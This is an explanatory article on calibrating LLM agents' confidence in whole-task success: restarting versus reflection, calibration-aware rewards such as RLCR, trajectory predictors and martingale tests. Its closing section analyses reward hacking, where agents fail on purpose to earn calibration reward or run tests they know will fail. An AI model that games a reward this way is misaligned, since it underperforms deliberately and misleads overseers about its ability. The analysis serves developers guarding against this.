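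This works even if the percentages aren't calibrated. When the agents were 90% to 94% confident, at most 53% of their answers were right, but when they were less than 70% confident, almost none were. Ou and colleagues used a separate set of questions to set the threshold, choosing the lowest confidence level at which the accepted answers were more accurate than average by a chosen margin.

On BrowseComp, the open model gpt-oss-120b answered 34% of the questions correctly in one attempt. With BrowseConf-Neg it answered 55% correctly, using 3.9 attempts on average. A confidence-weighted vote over ten attempts reached 52%. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59% when it started over and 54% with BrowseConf-Neg, possibly because asking for a different answer can lead the model away from a first answer that was right.

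### Why restarting won

*Last Step Matters* compared AUQ with BrowseConf-Neg, using two models on all three search benchmarks. Restarting gave higher accuracy every time for a similar average number of steps, probably mainly because it had a more reliable alarm. The table uses the published precision and recall to estimate the results for 1,000 runs, assuming 620 of them were going to fail.

| When and at what threshold | Runs flagged | Failures caught (of 620) | Successes flagged by mistake (of 380) |
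|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80% | 565 | 384 | 181 |
| Halfway, below 90% | 930 | 595 | 335 |
| At the end, below 80% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| At the end, below 90% | 535 | 471 | 64 |

At the halfway point, the lower threshold flags nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded, and the higher one flags almost every run. At the end, the 90% threshold catches three quarters of the failures and flags a sixth of the successes. Reflection may also add little in these tasks because the agents already often change direction without being told to.

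The two methods differ in more than timing, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. A restart clears the failed attempt from the agent's history, which could matter if self-conditioning makes an agent repeat earlier mistakes. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent is also told that its last answer was probably wrong. A test that restarts the agent from scratch when its confidence is low halfway through would show how much of the advantage comes from waiting until the end.

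Restarts also make the final confidence less reliable. In the table, about a third of the answers that pass the 90% threshold are wrong (149 of 465). On a question the agent can't answer, each attempt has about a one in four chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. If attempts were independent, the agent would have a 94% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten attempts. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, because the agent keeps trying until one of its confidence estimates is high enough. To get a trustworthy probability, developers should calibrate confidence on the answers the whole procedure returns, not on those from single attempts.

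Restarting also works only if the agent can safely repeat the task. Searching the web doesn't change it, but an agent that has bought the wrong ticket can't undo the purchase by starting again. Zhang and colleagues tested AUQ in simulations where actions have consequences, and nobody has shown that restarting would work better than AUQ in those simulations.

### Better early signals

All five models in *Last Step Matters* had open weights, because the researchers needed the probabilities of individual words. Confidence may predict failure earlier in the strongest closed models. Kimi K2.6, the largest and most successful of the five, had the highest AUROC at the halfway point, 0.67, but among the other four, AUROC showed no clear trend with size or success.

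The study also measured progress as a share of each run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. A live monitor can count only the steps taken so far, though that count alone can help predict the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed four models for up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. It also found that pooling forecasts from all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late in the run.

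An agent's behaviour may predict the outcome better than its confidence does. The outside monitor in *Last Step Matters* looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. It beat the working agent's confidence at the halfway point and even after only 10% of a run, when its AUROC was 0.62 against 0.56. Ma and colleagues also found a lot of repetition in failed runs. Their method, RUPA, links each step to the earlier steps it repeats, extends or responds to, and passes uncertainty along those links. It detected failures earlier than the methods they compared it with, but its AUROC for complete runs by Qwen3.5-27B was only 0.66. Both RUPA and the monitor use signals that agents already produce, but a developer could also train an agent's confidence on the outcomes of its runs.

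## Training an agent to predict the outcome of a whole task

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only right answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this doesn't train the model to report uncertainty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made the reward depend on the model's stated confidence as well. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara later applied the same idea to agents that take many steps.

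### A reward for honest confidence

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Y - (q-Y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single forecast. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

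$$E[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. A model that states the true probability earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

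Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. The last column of the table averages results on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
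|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward had an ECE of 0.37, the same as a model with 63% accuracy that states 100% confidence in every answer. Asking the trained model to first analyse its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's gain came from the reward.

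### From answers to whole runs

RLCR needs a grade for each answer, but an agent's individual steps often don't have one. Hathidara therefore had the agent state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and scored each forecast against the run's final outcome. The proof still holds if p stands for the chance of success given everything that has happened so far.

Training an agent to predict the outcome of a whole task avoids multiplying step estimates. In the example of the good and bad booking sites, a 20-step plan succeeds 56% of the time, and a run with no errors after ten steps succeeds 83% of the time. An agent rewarded for how well its predictions match outcomes gets the highest average reward by stating 56% at the start and 83% halfway through a run with no errors. It doesn't need to know each step's chance of success or how the steps depend on each other, because the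 outcomes already reflect both, as well as any mistakes the agent repairs.

The final outcome is a crude label for each step, because a sensible step in a run that later fails counts as a failure, and only many runs can average this out. Hathidara gets those runs from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, here six, and the training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If two of the six attempts succeed, a first-step forecast of 80% would score an average of 0.56 across the six, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast of 33% would score 0.78. The training also rewards success itself, with the same weight as the forecast.

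### Results in three simulated worlds

Hathidara used the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In the first experiment, Hathidara trained the model only on recordings of earlier runs. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop.

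Hathidara also tried six scoring formulas on the WebShop recordings. All gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when the reward ignored confidence. The formula based on absolute error was in this range even though reporting the true probability doesn't earn the highest expected reward under it. AUROC doesn't measure which formula gives the most accurate percentages.

In the main experiment, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld and then attempted 128 new tasks. Four versions used slightly different rewards for confidence, and a control version earned a reward only for writing its confidence in the right format.

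| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The training made the forecasts much better calibrated and somewhat better at telling successes from failures, without reducing the number of tasks solved.

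### How much of the gain is the base rate

Most of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent solved about 20% of the tasks, but only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs have more steps.

Over all steps, the trained agents' forecasts were no better by Brier score than always forecasting the base rate. Both scored in the range of 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the version. In the first three steps, the agents did slightly better, with Brier scores roughly 3% to 12% lower than the base-rate forecast's.

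Training may not have been necessary for the calibration. Platt scaling, fitted to a record of past outcomes, could have lowered the untrained agent's confidence and would probably have removed most of the ECE too. Hathidara did not compare the two methods. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of systems that forecast world events, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewards based only on outcomes can encourage a model to simply predict base rates.

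### Step number and task difficulty

A constant forecast does no better than chance on AUROC, but a forecast can score well using information unrelated to how a run is going. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs succeed after ten steps and the other 80 fail after 30. A rule that gives every step a lower score than the one before has an AUROC of 0.83 over all steps, because every step after the tenth belongs to a failure. Yet the rule gives all runs the same score at each of the first ten steps, so it can't tell during those steps which runs will succeed.

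In ALFWorld, too, the step number alone had a higher AUROC over all steps (0.82 to 0.85) than any version's confidence. On the recorded runs, a formula using the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79 in ALFWorld and 0.86 in TextWorld, again higher than the trained confidence. The step number helps predict the outcome because a run that has already taken many steps is less likely to succeed, but a developer can count steps without training the agent.

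Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC for several narrower comparisons. Using only early steps removes most of the advantage of counting steps. Comparing attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty, and comparing those attempts at the same step number also removes the advantage of counting.

| Forecasts compared in ALFWorld | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
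| First three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| First three steps, one average per task | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training improved the forecasts most clearly at the first step, when the agent had chosen an action but not yet seen its result. Without training, and with random sampling switched off, the agent forecast exactly a 50% chance of success at this step on all 64 tasks. After training, it gave lower forecasts for tasks it was likely to fail. When all six attempts at a hard task fail, as they often do, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first.

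Training did not make the agent better at telling which attempt at a given task would succeed. Hathidara had chosen this in advance as the main test, and all four versions failed it. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09, well within the noise. One version beat the format-only control by 0.13, but only five tasks had mixed results under both.

This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain. Even a perfect forecaster could also score poorly on the test early in a run. All attempts at a task begin from the same situation, so if the outcome depends on later luck, the forecaster would give them nearly the same probability. The comparison at equal step numbers is fairer because it includes later steps, but it showed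 no significant gain either.

An agent that can predict which tasks it will fail can refuse them or hand them to a person. But to decide whether to abandon one attempt and start another, it has to identify which attempts are going badly. Even for choosing tasks, training helped mainly by letting the agent predict failure sooner. If a user had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36% of attempts would have succeeded without training and 35% to 36% with it.

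### Other games and larger models

Hathidara also trained a separate agent from scratch in TextWorld, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%. On tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed, both before and after training, the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. Both gains were statistically significant, but there was no gain over whole runs.

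But the absolute figures are poor. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.51, still about chance, and the format-only control reached 0.52. Part of the improvement may come from the agent stating its confidence in a readable format more often, and Hathidara couldn't separate this effect from better prediction. The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent solved fewer than 2% of the tasks with or without training.

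With a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC in ALFWorld rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. *ANTE* (2026) trains a larger, 32-billion-parameter coding agent on its own forecasts, but these cover only the result of the next command or test, not whether the whole task will succeed. Such forecasts can be checked within seconds.

### A separate predictor for finished runs

A developer can also fit a second, simpler model to records of the agent's runs, without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduce each run to 48 numbers. These describe how the probabilities of the agent's words vary within a step and from one step to the next, what they were at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these numbers, using a standard statistical penalty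 to remove those that don't help the prediction. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), needs only a few hundred runs.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, HTC had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for the agents' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64, which again suggests that it mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds.

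An agent's internal state may contain information that its word probabilities leave out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the internal activity of three small coding models as they chose each action, and fitted a predictor of task success to the average. They compared it with HTC on the same runs of command-line, database and Python tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC was 0.76 for internal activity, 0.70 for HTC and 0.55 for a rescaled average of word probabilities. However, the rescaled average had the lowest ECE in four of the nine combinations.

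Mammen and colleagues ran each task once per model, so their results can't show whether the predictor detects failing attempts or just hard tasks. HTC's published results don't settle this either. Both methods also use the whole run as input, so their scores don't show whether they would help halfway through a task. *Last Step Matters* found that research agents' confidence at that point barely predicted the outcome.

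### Forecasts that drift

A coherent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which its own forecast will move. If an agent now says 60% but expects to say 40% in ten steps' time, it should say 40% already. Formally, if c is the stated chance of success after step t,

$$E[c_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] = c_t$$

Unbiased forecasts form what mathematicians call a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the current one. On the booking sites, an unbiased forecast starts at 56%. After ten steps, 67% of runs are free of errors and should get a forecast of 83%, while the rest have failed and should get 0%. The average is still 56%. Claude's forecasts in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues did not have this property.

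*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the idea into a test that can catch less obvious patterns. It fits a line that predicts the change in a forecast from the forecast before it:

$$c_{t+1} - c_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_t + \text{error}$$

For a coherent forecaster, β₁ is zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the forecaster is becoming more entrenched in its first opinion. If it is negative, forecasts swing too far and then come back. The test doesn't require knowing whether any run succeeded, so it is useful for work that is hard to grade. However, a forecaster that always forecasts 90% passes the test unless the developer adds each run's outcome as a final forecast of 0 or 1.

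Another version of the check measures how far forecasts move in total. For a coherent forecaster, the squared changes add up, on average, to the amount of uncertainty removed, where the uncertainty of a forecast c is c(1 − c). For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends with a known outcome, that average total is 0.25. Six changes between 40% and 60% add up to 0.24, even though the uncertainty is the same at both values.

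*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to five frontier models that chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments. The models overreacted to new results on every dataset, most of all to the first batch. In earlier work, models that forecast world events or reviewed papers did the opposite and drifted back towards their first opinion.

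Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual calculation. Suppose an agent always believes it has a 50% chance but reports 45% or 55% at random. After a report of 55%, the next is lower on average, and after 45% it is higher. β₁ is therefore −1, and the agent seems to overreact strongly even though its belief never changes. Asking for the forecast several times at each step would show how large this noise is.

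These studies tested beliefs about the outside world, not an agent's forecasts of its own success. The closest thing for such forecasts is a measure that Lin and colleagues propose in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. It calculates calibration separately at several checkpoints in a run, which exposes overconfidence late in the run.

Hathidara's published averages allow a similar rough check. The version with the simplest reward predicted a 19% chance of success on average in the first three steps, which matched the 19% of its runs that succeeded. Over all steps its average forecast was still 16%, although only about 5% of those steps came from successful runs. It didn't lower its forecasts enough in long runs. This may be partly because the reward includes a small bonus for avoiding extreme forecasts, which makes 14% the forecast that earns the most reward, even in a run that is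 certain to fail. The two versions with the lowest ECE over all steps, 0.05, were too pessimistic early on, predicting 10% to 11% on average when 19% to 20% of their runs would succeed.

Such a check has to include finished runs in the average. If 20 of 100 runs have already succeeded and the other 80 will fail, the correct forecast for those 80 is 0%. Counting only unfinished runs would make the average forecast appear to fall from 20% to 0%, even though the average over all 100 runs is still 20%.

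### New kinds of task

RLCR kept part of its benefit on unfamiliar questions, where the trained model's ECE of 0.21 was about half that of the untrained model. Its Brier score there was also 0.21, not far below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. On these questions, the model often gave conflicting answers when asked the same question more than once, with confidences in those answers that added up to more than 100%.

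Zhang and colleagues fitted an HTC predictor on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another. The results suggest that only part of a forecast carries over to new questions.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | ECE if fitted there | AUROC | AUROC if fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | HotpotQA (facts from several texts) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
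| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the predictor ranked the runs as well as one fitted to the new questions, but its percentages were off by 50 points on average because it had carried over the wrong base rate. A developer could correct most of this error by estimating the new base rate from a modest number of graded runs. If 10 out of 100 succeed, the base rate is probably between 5% and 17%. In the GPQA row, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling the percentages cannot fix.

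The predictor fitted on all seven question sets had an ECE of 0.12 on GAIA, the benchmark of web and file tasks, slightly better than the predictor fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score on these tasks, which require real planning, was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

Hathidara retrained the agent for each environment and never tested an agent trained in one environment on tasks from another. The small model that learned to forecast its token budget in Sokoban lost most of its reward on a new task. An agent's trained confidence therefore needs a fresh check whenever the work changes, starting with the base rate.

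### When it pays to fail

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts can lead it to make its outcome easier to forecast. If the reward is only the Brier term, an agent can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating a 0% chance of success. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so models, especially larger ones, could exploit the reward this way.

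RLCR removes the temptation because it also pays for being right, but the balance matters. If the Brier term counts w times as much as success, an honest agent with a chance p earns on average

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

With w at 1, this is p², and an agent never gains by failing on purpose. With w at 2, an agent with a 40% chance of success earns −0.08 on average, so it would do better to fail on purpose and earn zero, as it would with any chance below 50%. The logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest forecasts, makes this problem worse. When it is added to a reward of 1 for success, an agent does better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Raising the reward for success can't fully fix this, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

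Hathidara gave success and forecasting equal weight, which is safe by this calculation. But equal weighting still leaves little incentive to improve at hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% increases an honest agent's expected reward by 0.01, compared with 0.10 if only success were rewarded. In ALFWorld, the trained agents solved about as many tasks as the untrained one, so they don't seem to have given up. However, they weren't large models with much skill at exploiting a reward.

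The coding agent in *ANTE* earns the full forecasting reward when it correctly predicts that a test will fail, provided that the command runs properly. This is reasonable because programmers often run a test to confirm a bug before fixing it. But an agent could collect the reward by running tests that it knows will fail. Whether doing so increases its total reward depends on how much more it earns for solving the task. A developer can check for this behavior by tracking how often the agent predicts failure during training, and by comparing its success rate with that of an agent trained without the forecasting reward.
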